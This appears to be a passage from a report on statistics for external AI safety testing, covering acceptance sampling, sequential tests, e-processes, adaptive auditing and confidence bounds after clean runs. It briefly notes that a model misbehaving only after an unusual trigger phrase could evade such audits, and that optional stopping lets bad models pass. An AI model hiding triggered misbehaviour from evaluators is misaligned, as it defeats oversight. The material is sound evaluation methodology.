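Once an evaluator has chosen a model to examine, it has to decide how many test cases to run and how many failures to allow. Factories make a similar decision with *acceptance sampling*. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch of goods, then accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defective items in the sample.

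### From telephone parts to test cases

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling in the 1920s for the Bell telephone system in the United States. They wanted to protect the buyer from poor batches at the lowest inspection cost, as they explained in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Their *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) gave inspectors ready-made plans.

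Acceptance sampling came into wider use because of the Second World War. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes how the military used it for bullets, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none would have risked malfunctions in battle. Bell staff helped design the wartime plans, which evolved into a general military standard, according to *The Continuing Evolution of the Military Standard 105D Sampling System* (1982).

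In AI testing, the *lot*, or batch, is the population of situations a model may encounter, such as all the chemistry questions the public will ask it. An *item* is one test case, and a *defective* item is one the model fails. The share of defective items in the lot is the model's failure rate.

Dodge and Romig advise against putting pieces made under different conditions in the same lot, and the same advice applies to conversations from different situations. A model may fail far more often under attack than in ordinary use, but if attacks make up only 2% of conversations, a random sample of 61 will include about one attack on average. An evaluator that cares about attacks should treat them as a separate lot with its own tests.

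The sample also has to be random. Dodge and Romig describe drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl. An evaluator could do the equivalent by collecting a large pool of realistic cases and using software to pick cases from it at random. Experts can often find failures faster by writing cases they expect to cause trouble, but the formulas below don't apply to cases chosen that way.

### Why 61 tests and two failures

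A *single plan* consists of two numbers. The evaluator runs n tests and accepts the model if at most c of them are failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of exactly k failures is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tests fail. The probability that the model passes is the sum P(0) + P(1) + … + P(c). A graph of this probability against the true failure rate is the plan's *operating characteristic*.

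Suppose an evaluator considers a failure rate of 1% tolerable and one of 10% intolerable. The evaluator wants to reject a model with the tolerable rate at most 5% of the time (the producer's risk) and accept one with the intolerable rate at most 5% of the time (the consumer's risk). For any fixed number of allowed failures, adding tests makes both models more likely to be rejected. The limit on the producer's risk therefore sets a maximum number of tests, and the limit on the consumer's risk sets a minimum.

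| Failures allowed | Most tests that keep the producer's risk within 5% | Fewest tests that keep the consumer's risk within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 29 |
| 1 | 35 | 46 |
| 2 | 82 | 61 |

No plan that allows 0 or 1 failures can meet both limits. With 2 failures allowed, any number of tests from 61 to 82 meets both, so the plan with the fewest tests is n = 61 and c = 2. Its producer's risk is 2.3% and its consumer's risk is 4.9%.

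| True failure rate | Probability that the model passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 88% |
| 3% | 72% |
| 5% | 41% |
| 7% | 19% |
| 10% | 5% |

The plan offers little protection against models whose failure rates fall between the two chosen rates. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 41% chance of passing, and an evaluator that finds this unacceptable would need to set a lower intolerable rate. A pass also doesn't give a precise estimate of the failure rate. Dodge and Romig use the number of defects only to decide what to do with the lot.

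As with the automated screen, the share of bad models among those that pass depends on the share among those tested. If nine in ten of the models sent to the experts had a failure rate of 10% and the rest had a rate of 1%, about 31% of the models that passed would be bad, although the consumer's risk is only 4.9%.

A plan with a larger sample can require less inspection overall. Dodge and Romig give an example with lots of 1,000 pieces, in which inspectors check every piece of a rejected lot. Two possible plans give the buyer the same protection. Sampling 75 pieces and allowing no defects rejects 29% of typical lots, so inspectors check an average of 340 pieces per lot. Sampling 170 pieces and allowing 2 defects rejects only 4%, which lowers the average to 205.

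An AI evaluator could similarly choose to run 29 tests and allow no failures. This protects the public from a 10% failure rate about as well as the 61-test plan does, but it rejects a quarter of models whose failure rate is a tolerable 1%. For those models, the 61-test plan takes less work overall if investigating and retesting a rejected model takes more work than about 140 tests. The shorter plan suits developers whose models are much better than they need to be, since a model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass 97% of the time.

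### Testing in two rounds

A *double plan* lets the evaluator stop early when the first results are clear. In the 1% against 10% example, the evaluator could run 35 tests, accept the model if there are no failures, and reject it if there are 3 or more. After 1 or 2 failures, the evaluator would run 40 more tests and accept the model if there are at most 2 failures across all 75.

This plan keeps both risks under 5%, at 3.4% for the producer and 3.6% for the consumer. A model with a failure rate of 1% has no failures in the first round 70% of the time and needs a second round 29% of the time. It therefore needs an average of 35 + 0.29 × 40, or about 47, tests, compared with 61 under the single plan.

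The average falls because the first round is usually enough to accept a very good model or reject a very bad one. At a failure rate of 10%, the plan takes about 46 tests on average. Models in between need the second round more often, but the average is never more than about 59 tests, which occurs at a failure rate of about 4%. Any one evaluation can still take 75 tests, so the evaluator has to keep enough expert time available for all 75.

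The double plan is worthwhile only if the tests it saves outweigh the expected cost of arranging a second round. For a model with a 1% failure rate, it saves about 14 tests on average and requires a second round 29% of the time, so it is cheaper only if arranging that round, including the delay, costs less than about 49 tests. For a model with a 5% failure rate, the break-even cost is about 5 tests.

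Dodge and Romig found that double plans generally reduced inspection by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 50%. But the cost of interrupting work and handling goods again often made single plans the better choice. Single plans will often be better for external evaluation too. If the developer has to renew the experts' access or the experts have left for another project, a second round could delay a release by weeks to save a few days of testing. A double plan makes more sense when both rounds fit into one visit. Sequential plans, which allow a decision after every test, would be impractical if each decision required a new appointment.

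### A trial on labelled data

Researchers have already tried acceptance sampling on hand-labelled data used to train and test AI, where experts check some of the labels for mistakes. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) compares acceptance sampling with the more usual approach of estimating the error rate.

They simulated 1,000 inspections of each of two datasets whose errors earlier researchers had counted. In CoNLL 2003, which labels names in text, 6.4% of sentences contained an error. Under strict limits, with an error rate of 1% acceptable and 3% unacceptable, nearly all the inspections correctly rejected the data. A single sampling plan required experts to check 585 sentences. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point would have required checking at least 803.

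Under the same limits, the results were mixed for IMDB, a set of film reviews with an error rate of 2.0%, as expected for a rate between the two limits. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling could halve the number of checks across the methods they tested, and that sequential plans reduced it the most.

Double plans typically needed as many checks as single plans, or more, unless inspectors stopped the second round as soon as its outcome was certain. Other double plans may therefore not match the saving from 61 tests to 47, so an evaluator should calculate the average number of tests for a double plan before choosing it.

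These were simulations on finished datasets, and Klie and colleagues say the method still needs testing in real annotation projects. But the task resembles external evaluation, because in both cases scarce experts must judge a large body of material from a sample.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

The number of tests depends heavily on the two failure rates. The table gives the smallest single plan for several pairs of rates, with both risks at most 5%.

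| Tolerable rate | Intolerable rate | Tests | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 61 | 2 |
| 1% | 7% | 109 | 3 |
| 1% | 5% | 181 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 628 | 2 |

If each test took an expert an hour, the first plan would take about eight working days and the last about 79. An evaluator can use statistics to work out how much testing each choice requires, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is acceptable and who should bear the risk of a mistake.

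A dispute over EU rules for testing measuring instruments shows how much can depend on that decision. The rules let inspectors test a sample of instruments, such as electricity meters, instead of every one. They link a 95% chance of accepting a lot to a fault rate of "less than 1%", and a 5% chance to a rate of "less than 7%". In its *Measuring Instruments Directive (2014/32/EU) Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018), WELMEC, the association of Europe's measurement authorities, took the first condition to mean that a lot with 1% faulty instruments must have less than a 95% chance of passing. On that reading, the producer's risk, which is the chance that such a lot is rejected, must be more than 5% and has no upper limit.

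Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, calculated that inspectors following this reading could test as few as 42 instruments and accept a lot only if none of them were faulty. This plan would reject 34% of large lots in which 1% of instruments were faulty, a rate known as the producer's risk. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, argued that the law should instead limit both the producer's and the consumer's risk to 5%. For large lots, inspectors would then need to test 109 instruments and allow up to 3 faults, which would lower the producer's risk to 2.4%.

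Both plans give consumers almost the same protection against a 7% fault rate. The extra 67 tests mainly protect manufacturers from having good products rejected. The law's wording did not settle whether manufacturers deserve that protection, which is a question of fairness and cost. WELMEC revised its guide in 2024 and, according to its *Guides*, took recent research into account.

Klauenberg and colleagues also question whether one pair of rates should apply to every instrument. A faulty power meter in a nuclear plant can do far more damage than an inaccurate drinking cup in a fast-food restaurant. They suggest varying the limits with the potential harm and perhaps letting producers choose their own risk of wrongful rejection.

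That division of responsibility would be reasonable for AI too. A regulator could set the intolerable rate and the consumer's risk for each kind of failure, since the public bears the harm. A developer that wanted more protection against wrongful rejection could pay for extra tests. When experts are scarce, however, those tests take time that could go to another model, so the regulator may need to limit them. Everyone should agree on the plan before testing starts, because an evaluator that has just seen a third failure will be under pressure to set the limit at three.

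The regulator should also consider how widely people will use the model. A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million conversations and 10 million in a billion, so wider use is a reason to set a lower limit on the failure rate, which requires more tests. For a given limit, the number of tests hardly depends on the population's size when the population is large, so the regulator would learn as much from 61 tests about a billion conversations as about a million. Müller criticises the official European plans for this reason, because they require 800 tests for some very large lots although the law's two conditions do not.

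### Where the factory analogy breaks down

The calculations hold when experts test one version of a model on random cases from a stated population and recognise every failure. These conditions are harder to meet for AI models than for telephone parts.

Failures often come in groups, since a model that mishandles one question about a poison will probably mishandle similar ones. The formula still holds if the evaluator draws each case independently from the whole population, but it fails if the test cases are related to one another. If 60 tests were 30 pairs of near-identical prompts in which both prompts always gave the same result, the consumer's risk would rise from about 5% to 18%. Klie and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by sampling whole sentences, because the labels within a sentence often depend on each other.

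Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. That is plausible when inspectors check whether a part fits a gauge, but much less plausible when experts judge a long answer about laboratory technique. If experts recognised only 80% of failures, a model with a 10% failure rate would pass the 61-test plan 12% of the time instead of 5%.

A factory lot stays the same after inspection, but a model is used in situations that keep changing. Users find new uses for it, and attackers repeat the requests that work. If a model gives dangerous help on 1% of attempts, even an amateur who tries ten times has nearly a 10% chance of getting it, assuming the attempts are independent. The evaluator could allow for repeated attempts by treating a series of ten as one item.

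Dodge and Romig's inspectors replace each defective piece and leave the others alone, but a developer that retrains a model to remove a failure may change its behaviour everywhere. The retrained model is therefore a new lot and needs a fresh sample.

Sampling also does little to distinguish equally good models. *Acceptance Sampling* describes a plan for a production process that averaged 4% defective items. The plan rejected 18.5% of lots, but the accepted lots still averaged 3.6% defective, and the rejected lots were not much worse. If every version of a model had a true failure rate of 4%, the 61-test plan would likewise accept 56% of the versions and reject the rest by chance.

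The analogy is weakest when a single failure could be catastrophic. Dodge and Romig warn that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when inspectors could check every piece, but an evaluator cannot check every possible conversation with a model. Allowing two failures in 61 tests may be sensible for bad medical advice that a doctor will review, but not for working instructions for a biological weapon. Even if no failures were allowed in 29 tests, a model that gave such instructions once in every 1,000 requests would pass 97% of the time. For such dangers, experts should look for the requests most likely to succeed, and one confirmed failure should be enough to hold the model back.

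## When can an evaluator stop testing early?

A fixed plan, such as 61 tests with at most two failures, uses as much expert time on a model that is clearly good after 30 tests as on a borderline one. Stopping early would free the experts to examine another model. But an evaluator who watches the results and stops at a convenient moment will make more mistakes than the plan allows, unless the stopping rule corrects for this.

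### How repeated looks raise the error rate

An ordinary test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst looks at the results once, at a point fixed in advance. Each extra look is another chance for random variation to cause a false alarm. With five equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It would be 23% if the looks were independent, but each look includes the data from earlier ones.

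Checking the results more often makes the problem worse. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies in which an analyst checked the results up to 100 times and stopped at the first significant one, and 37.6% of the studies gave a false alarm. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, checking the results after every batch. The procedure wrongly declared one particular system better 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check.

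The same thing can happen with sampling plans. A model with a 10% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of passing a plan that allows no failures in 29 tests, and the same is true of plans that allow at most one failure in 46 tests or two in 61. But if the evaluator starts with the 29-test plan and moves to the next one whenever the model doesn't pass, keeping the earlier results, the model passes 9% of the time. A developer that asks for a few more tests after each disappointing result raises its model's chance of passing in the same way.

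### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the *sequential probability ratio test*. After every test case, the evaluator calculates how much more likely the results so far would be if the model were bad than if it were good. For a bad rate of 10% and a good rate of 1%, the ratio after n tests with k failures is:

(0.10/0.01)ᵏ × (0.90/0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Taking logarithms turns this into a running score that starts at zero. Each failure adds ln(10), or 2.30, and each pass subtracts 0.095.

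The evaluator rejects the model when the ratio reaches an upper limit, A. Any sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as likely for the bad model as for the good one, so the evaluator is at least A times as likely to reject the bad model as the good one. If the evaluator wants to reject the bad model 95% of the time and the good one 5% of the time, A can be at most 95/5 = 19. The same reasoning for acceptance gives a lower limit of 1/19. On the logarithmic scale, the limits are plus and minus 2.94.

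A model with no failures passes after 31 tests, because 31 × 0.095 is just over 2.94. One failure delays acceptance until test 57, and two failures delay it until test 82. A second failure within the first 19 tests is enough for rejection.

Wald approximated the average number of tests by dividing the average final score by the average change per test. A good model's score changes on average by 0.01 × 2.30 − 0.99 × 0.095 = −0.071 per test. The score finishes at −2.94 in 95% of evaluations and at +2.94 in the other 5%, an average of −2.65, so the evaluation averages about 37 tests. For a bad model, the average change is +0.144 per test, so the evaluation averages about 18 tests.

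The approximation assumes that the score stops exactly at a limit, but a single failure can push the score well past the upper limit. An exact calculation gives an average of 40 tests for the good model and 24 for the bad one. The actual producer's risk is 2.3% and the consumer's risk is 5.0%, almost the same as for the 61-test plan. For a fair comparison, an evaluator using the 61-test plan should also stop at the third failure, when the model can no longer pass.

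| True failure rate | Average tests, 61-test plan stopped at a third failure | Average tests, Wald's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 40 |
| 4% | 52 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 24 |

Most of the saving therefore comes from good models. If each test takes an hour, Wald's test would save about two and a half working days per good model. It saves almost nothing on models whose failure rates fall between the two rates, and about a quarter of evaluations of models with a 4% failure rate would need more than 61 tests.

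Wald's test has no maximum length, which makes it hard to schedule. The evaluator can stop at 82 tests and reject any model that hasn't passed by then. This keeps the producer's risk at 4.2% and the consumer's risk at 4.9%. As with a double plan, the experts have to reserve time for the maximum number of tests, so early stopping is useful only if they have other work ready when an evaluation ends early.

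### Testing as betting

Wald's test requires the evaluator to continue until the score reaches one of the limits. Real evaluations also end when the money runs out, access expires or a developer wants an answer. Newer methods let the evaluator stop for these reasons by treating a test as a series of bets.

Suppose a bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that a model's failure rate is 1%. Each failure multiplies the bettor's money by 10, and each pass multiplies it by 0.909. These are the same ratios as in Wald's test. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.909 = 1, so the bettor neither gains nor loses money on average.

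An *e-process* is a measure of evidence that behaves like this bettor's wealth. It never falls below zero and, if the claim is true, its average is at most 1 no matter when the evaluator stops. The evaluator rejects the claim when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of rejecting a true claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is $20.

If the claim is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the chance were higher, a bettor who quit on reaching $20 would have an average wealth of more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The evaluator can therefore check after every test and stop for any reason, or continue after a planned end. However, the bettor must place each bet before seeing the result, and the evaluator must count every result.

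To show that a model is acceptable, the evaluator bets against the claim that its failure rate is at least 10%. Each pass now multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. The table compares the number of tests needed to reach $20 with the number needed in fixed plans that also limit the consumer's risk to 5%.

| Failures | Fixed plan allowing that number | E-process |
|---|---|---|
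| 0 | 29 | 32 |
| 1 | 46 | 57 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 |

An evaluator who can stop at any time needs 3 more tests than under a fixed plan if there are no failures, and 21 more if there are two. The fixed-plan figures hold only if the evaluator chose the allowed number of failures in advance. The number of extra tests also depends on the bets, which here suit a model that fails 1% of the time. With bets designed for a 3% failure rate, the evaluator would need 40 tests instead of 32 after no failures, and 75 instead of 82 after two.

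Larger simulations also show that allowing repeated checks can require more data. The e-process that Patra and Jha used raised false alarms in only 2.2% of studies with 100 checks, well below its 5% limit. This is safe, but a test with a false-alarm rate below its limit usually needs more data to detect a real effect. In one of Hait's comparisons, a test with one planned check would have needed about 558 paired trials for a 90% chance of finding the better system, while a method that allowed continuous checking took a median of 965. Hait cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable because the methods provide different guarantees.

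### Searching for failures and testing at the same time

The methods so far assume that test cases are a random sample, but experts usually follow up whatever looks suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, May 2026) shows what an evaluator can conclude from such a search.

A *failure mode* here is a group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in the experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. Chemistry questions could be one such group. The auditor picks a group, tests a random case from it, and uses the result to decide what to test next.

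The audit tests two opposing claims. The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode, so rejecting it means that the auditor has found one. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search will succeed, meaning that from some point within a budget of m tests onwards, the auditor will pick only failing groups. Rejecting this second null means that the system has passed this particular audit.

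"The auditor finds a failure mode" and "the system has no failure mode" are not exact opposites, because both are false if a failure mode exists and the auditor never finds it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two claims become opposites as the budget grows if the search is *consistent*, meaning that it eventually settles on a failing group whenever there is one. Passing the audit shows that the system has no failure mode only under these conditions.

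An auditor's result depends heavily on how it searches for failures. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time on a group that makes up 5% of inputs, and 95% of the time on everything else. Its overall accuracy is about 93%, so an auditor that only samples at random from all inputs, with a threshold of 85%, would eventually pass it. The statistics would be correct, but the system would still be wrong 40% of the time on the smaller group.

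One further theorem shows that no valid procedure can pass a system before test m with a probability above its own error rate, because the auditor might still be about to find a failure. The audit can, however, *fail* a system at any time. The other theorem shows that the auditor can run both tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple testing, since at most one of the claims can be true.

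Both tests use e-processes. The simplest version is Wald's likelihood ratio, with the two accuracy rates fixed in advance. A more flexible version uses earlier results to estimate how badly the system is likely to do, and sets the bets accordingly. Another divides the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that an auditor who needs time to find a weak spot doesn't lose most of the stake while searching.

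Zhou and colleagues tried these versions on 448 graduate-level science questions with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold for accuracy was 85%, and the flawed systems scored between 25% and 77% on chemistry, depending on the severity of the flaw. The automated auditor wasn't given the subject of each question. It trained a small neural network on the results so far and concentrated on questions that the network predicted the system would get wrong.

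Auditors that combined adjustable bets with several starting points detected flaws most often. Those that fixed their sampling in advance did much worse and often passed flawed systems. An auditor that knew exactly where the flaw was could detect it in as few as 15 to 25 tests. This is the best case for using expert knowledge, and an auditor that has to search for the flaw will usually need more tests.

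The method also worked on a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. Eleven categories fell below the passing threshold of 83%. The auditor learned to sample these more often, and an auditor with prior knowledge of the weak categories again finished soonest.

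These flaws were tied to particular topics, which a text-based search can pick up. A model that misbehaves only after an unusual phrase could be much harder to catch. The minimum group size is also a limitation, because many dangerous requests make up far less than 5% of ordinary use. This is another reason to test attacks separately. If the auditor writes the test cases instead of sampling them, the conclusion applies only to cases of that kind. Zhou and colleagues warn against claiming that a system is robust when the auditor is weak, and suggest combining expert knowledge with a systematic search.

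### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Evaluators sometimes want to measure a model's performance rather than pass or fail it. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released optstop, a software package that ends this kind of test once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works.

Optstop calculates a *credible interval*, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. By default, it stops testing when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It applies this rule to each question, which a model may answer several times, and to the whole task. It also stops if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

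Pilditch tested the package in nine settings: three kinds of scoring, each at low, middling and high performance. Each full evaluation had about 200 questions with 10 attempts at each, or about 2,000 runs. Stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of those runs. The shortened evaluations gave scores within 0.6 percentage points of the full ones on average, and the largest difference was 2.2 points.

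Savings were largest for continuous scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. They also depended on the starting point of 10 attempts per question, and an evaluation that planned fewer attempts would save less. In the three settings with continuous scores, optstop stopped after 54 to 142 runs, before running every question at least once. That is acceptable for estimating an average, but it would be risky for a safety test, where a skipped question might reveal a dangerous ability.

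Stopping early is especially risky when successes are rare, because a run of failures can make a model look incapable. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the actual width has to be below 1 percentage point. None of the nine settings triggered this rule, because the lowest success rate was about 5%.

Pilditch tested the rule separately on simulated data in which the model succeeded in 0.65% of runs. Without the extra caution, the evaluation stopped after 120 runs with an estimated success rate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, the evaluation took 910 runs and the estimate was 0.8%. But in this experiment the caution applied to any estimate below 10%. Under the default limit of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% would probably not have triggered it, so an evaluator looking for rare abilities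 should raise the limit.

The extra caution applies only to scores near zero, not to those near 100%. An evaluator measuring how often a model behaves safely should therefore count failures instead, so that rare failures give a score near zero.

### What the Bayesian guarantee leaves out

The package's intervals are *Bayesian*, which means they combine the data with a prior estimate of what is likely. Under the stopping rule principle, the resulting probabilities depend on the data and the prior but not on why the evaluator stopped. A *frequentist* guarantee, such as an e-process provides, instead limits how often the procedure will be wrong over many evaluations, whatever the true failure rate.

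An evaluator's prior beliefs about a model can greatly change how soon it stops testing. Suppose that a model's failure rate is either 1% (good) or 10% (bad), and that the evaluator accepts the model once the probability that it is bad falls below 5%. If the evaluator initially thinks the two rates are equally likely, it needs 31 straight passes, as in Wald's test. If it initially thinks that nine in ten models are good, it needs only 8, but a bad model has a 43% chance of passing 8 tests in a row.

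If nine in ten models really are good, fewer than 5% of those that pass the 8 tests will be bad. If only half are good, about 32% of those that pass will be bad. The Bayesian rule needs fewer tests because it assumes that most submitted models are good, and that assumption would benefit a developer with a bad model.

Pilditch's own simulations also show that Bayesian intervals can be too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time across a wide range of success rates. Early stopping did not cause this, because the sample sizes were fixed. Patra and Jha add that when results are checked repeatedly, Bayesian methods control false alarms only if the prior and the hypotheses meet certain conditions.

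Precision-based stopping is therefore better suited to the automated screen, where a slightly wrong interval can be corrected later. For a release decision, an evaluator should use a limit on the consumer's risk that doesn't depend on a prior.

### Choosing the questions and the guarantees

Betting can also estimate the success rate. The evaluator runs a separate bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates whose bettors haven't yet reached $20. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a range that updates after each test and has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate throughout the evaluation.

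Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to narrow this range faster by using earlier models' answers to predict which questions would reveal the most about a new one. Wrong predictions slowed progress. Concentrating on a few questions also slowed it, because a question with only a tiny chance of being chosen must count heavily when it is chosen, which forces the bettor to make smaller bets. Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the more elaborate methods.

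This is consistent with the success of adaptive searching in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because a targeted search is useful for finding a weak spot, while a simple random sample is hard to beat for measuring an average.

The number of guarantees can affect how much testing is needed far more than the choice of questions does. Hait used stored answers to compare two language models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, across 57 academic subjects. A *pooled* design gave one guarantee about the average difference and identified the better model after a median of 305 paired trials. A *stratified* design gave a separate guarantee for each subject and needed about 24,000 to 30,000 trials, depending on how much weight each subject received.

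The stratified design required so much testing because it divided the 5% error allowance among 57 subjects and then added up their uncertainties. Hait acknowledges that this design is deliberately conservative if only the average matters, and that sharper stratified methods exist. The 99% saving therefore reflects the extra testing needed for 57 separate guarantees in one dataset, not a general advantage of pooling.

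Pooling can also hide a weak area. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on one topic out of five and 1% of the time on the others. Its average failure rate is 2.8%, and the 61-test plan would pass it about 76% of the time. An evaluator that cares about each topic could run Wald's test separately on each one and accept the model only if it passes all five.

This doesn't require a stricter limit for each topic, because the evaluator can wrongly accept the model only if the weak topic passes its own test, which happens about 5% of the time. Hait uses the same principle to show that one model leads another under three weightings of the subjects. The test took a median of 285 trials, compared with about 200 for one weighting and 445 for estimating the lead separately under each.

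Testing the five topics separately would still take about 200 tests for a good model, instead of 40 with pooling, and would raise the chance of wrongly rejecting it from 2.3% to about 11%. Separate testing is justified when a failure in one topic would be dangerous by itself. If the topics are only different kinds of routine question, pooling them is a better use of the experts' time.

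## How much confidence can a limited external test set support?

Suppose experts run 50 test cases on a model and find no failures. The model may never fail, but one that fails on 5% of cases would also pass all 50 tests about 8% of the time. An evaluator can calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. That limit rises if the test cases resemble one another or the graders miss failures, and it may not apply if the tests differ from real use.

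### What a clean result rules out

If a model fails on a share p of cases and the evaluator draws each case independently, the probability of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. As with clean random audits, the evaluator rules out every failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 tests, the bound is 5.8%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n, or 6% here.

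The 5.8% is an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence, which means that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 50 tests. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is below 5.8%. The limit is also not an estimate of the rate, since a model that fails 0.001% of the time is more likely to pass all 50 tests than one that fails 5% of the time.

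| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Working days at an hour per test | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 7 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 37 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 374 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3,745 | 100 |

One expert could rule out a 1% failure rate in about two months, but ruling out a 0.01% rate would take 15 years. Any failures found would raise the upper bound on the failure rate. With 50 tests, the bound is 5.8% if there are no failures, 9.1% if there is one, and 12.1% if there are two.

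The last column multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does to estimate failures after release. The total also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper compares a strict definition that counts only harmful answers, a broader one that also counts any other answer that isn't a refusal, and a third that adds gibberish. An evaluator should publish its definition of failure along with the bound.

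If a model passes 50 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 58,000 per million uses, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one per million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even the lower limit might be too weak for AI agents in constant use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure could still produce many failures.

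### Error bars for small samples

Evaluators often calculate a range for the failure rate with a standard formula based on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed failure rate. After 50 tests without a failure, p̂ is zero and the formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. With one to three failures in 50, the range includes negative failure rates, which are impossible.

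Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions to measure how often such ranges miss the true rate. At 100 questions, 95% ranges contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, also performed poorly. After 50 passes and no failures, every resample also contains 50 passes, so the bootstrap estimates no uncertainty at all.

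*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against using the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. In one set of simulations with 15 items, bootstrap ranges contained the true value only about 69% of the time, compared with about 96% for the Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

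Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and find the exact method too cautious for general use. But that caution is useful when the aim is to limit a dangerous failure rate. After 50 tests with no failures, the one-sided Wilson limit is 5.1%, while the exact limit is the 5.8% calculated above. A model with a failure rate of 5.2% would have a 7% chance of passing all 50 tests, so the Wilson limit would be too low more often than the intended 5% of the time.

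### Related prompts

Because similar prompts tend to pass or fail together, an extra version of the same question provides less information than a new question would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tests:

effective tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of cases in each family of related prompts. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if every case in a family gives the same result. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests, in 30 families of 10, and finds no failures.

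| Correlation within families | Effective tests | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

At a correlation of 0.3, nearly three quarters of the testing does nothing to tighten the bound. Spreading the same 300 tests over 100 families of three would lower the bound from 3.6% to 1.6%.

The adjustment gives the exact precision of an average, but only an approximate bound when a test finds no failures. If failure rates vary between families according to a beta distribution, a common assumption, the exact bound at a correlation of 0.3 is 2.3%. If about a tenth of the families fail a third of the time and the rest never fail, the exact bound is 3.1%. Both are below the adjusted bound of 3.6%, which is therefore conservative in these two cases.

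The evaluator also can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because there are no failures to compare. The evaluator can borrow an estimate from earlier models that did fail, or count each family as a single test and accept the 9.5% bound. The usual correction for clustered data doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues found it unreliable in small samples, and after a clean run it gives a confidence interval of zero width, as the simple formula does.

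### Failures that graders miss

If graders recognise only 80% of failures, a model with a true failure rate of 5% will appear to fail 4% of the time. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the upper bound on the failure rate by 0.8. This raises the bound from 5.8% to 7.3% for fifty clean tests, and from 3.6% to about 4.5% for the 300 related tests.

The 80% detection rate is an estimate. Suppose the evaluator mixes 20 known failures into the graders' work and the graders catch 16. The evaluator can then be 95% confident only that their true detection rate is at least 60%. Dividing by 0.6 instead of 0.8 would raise the bound for the 300 related tests to about 6%. Since the original bound and the 60% bound can each be wrong 5% of the time, the combined result has at least 90% confidence rather than 95%.

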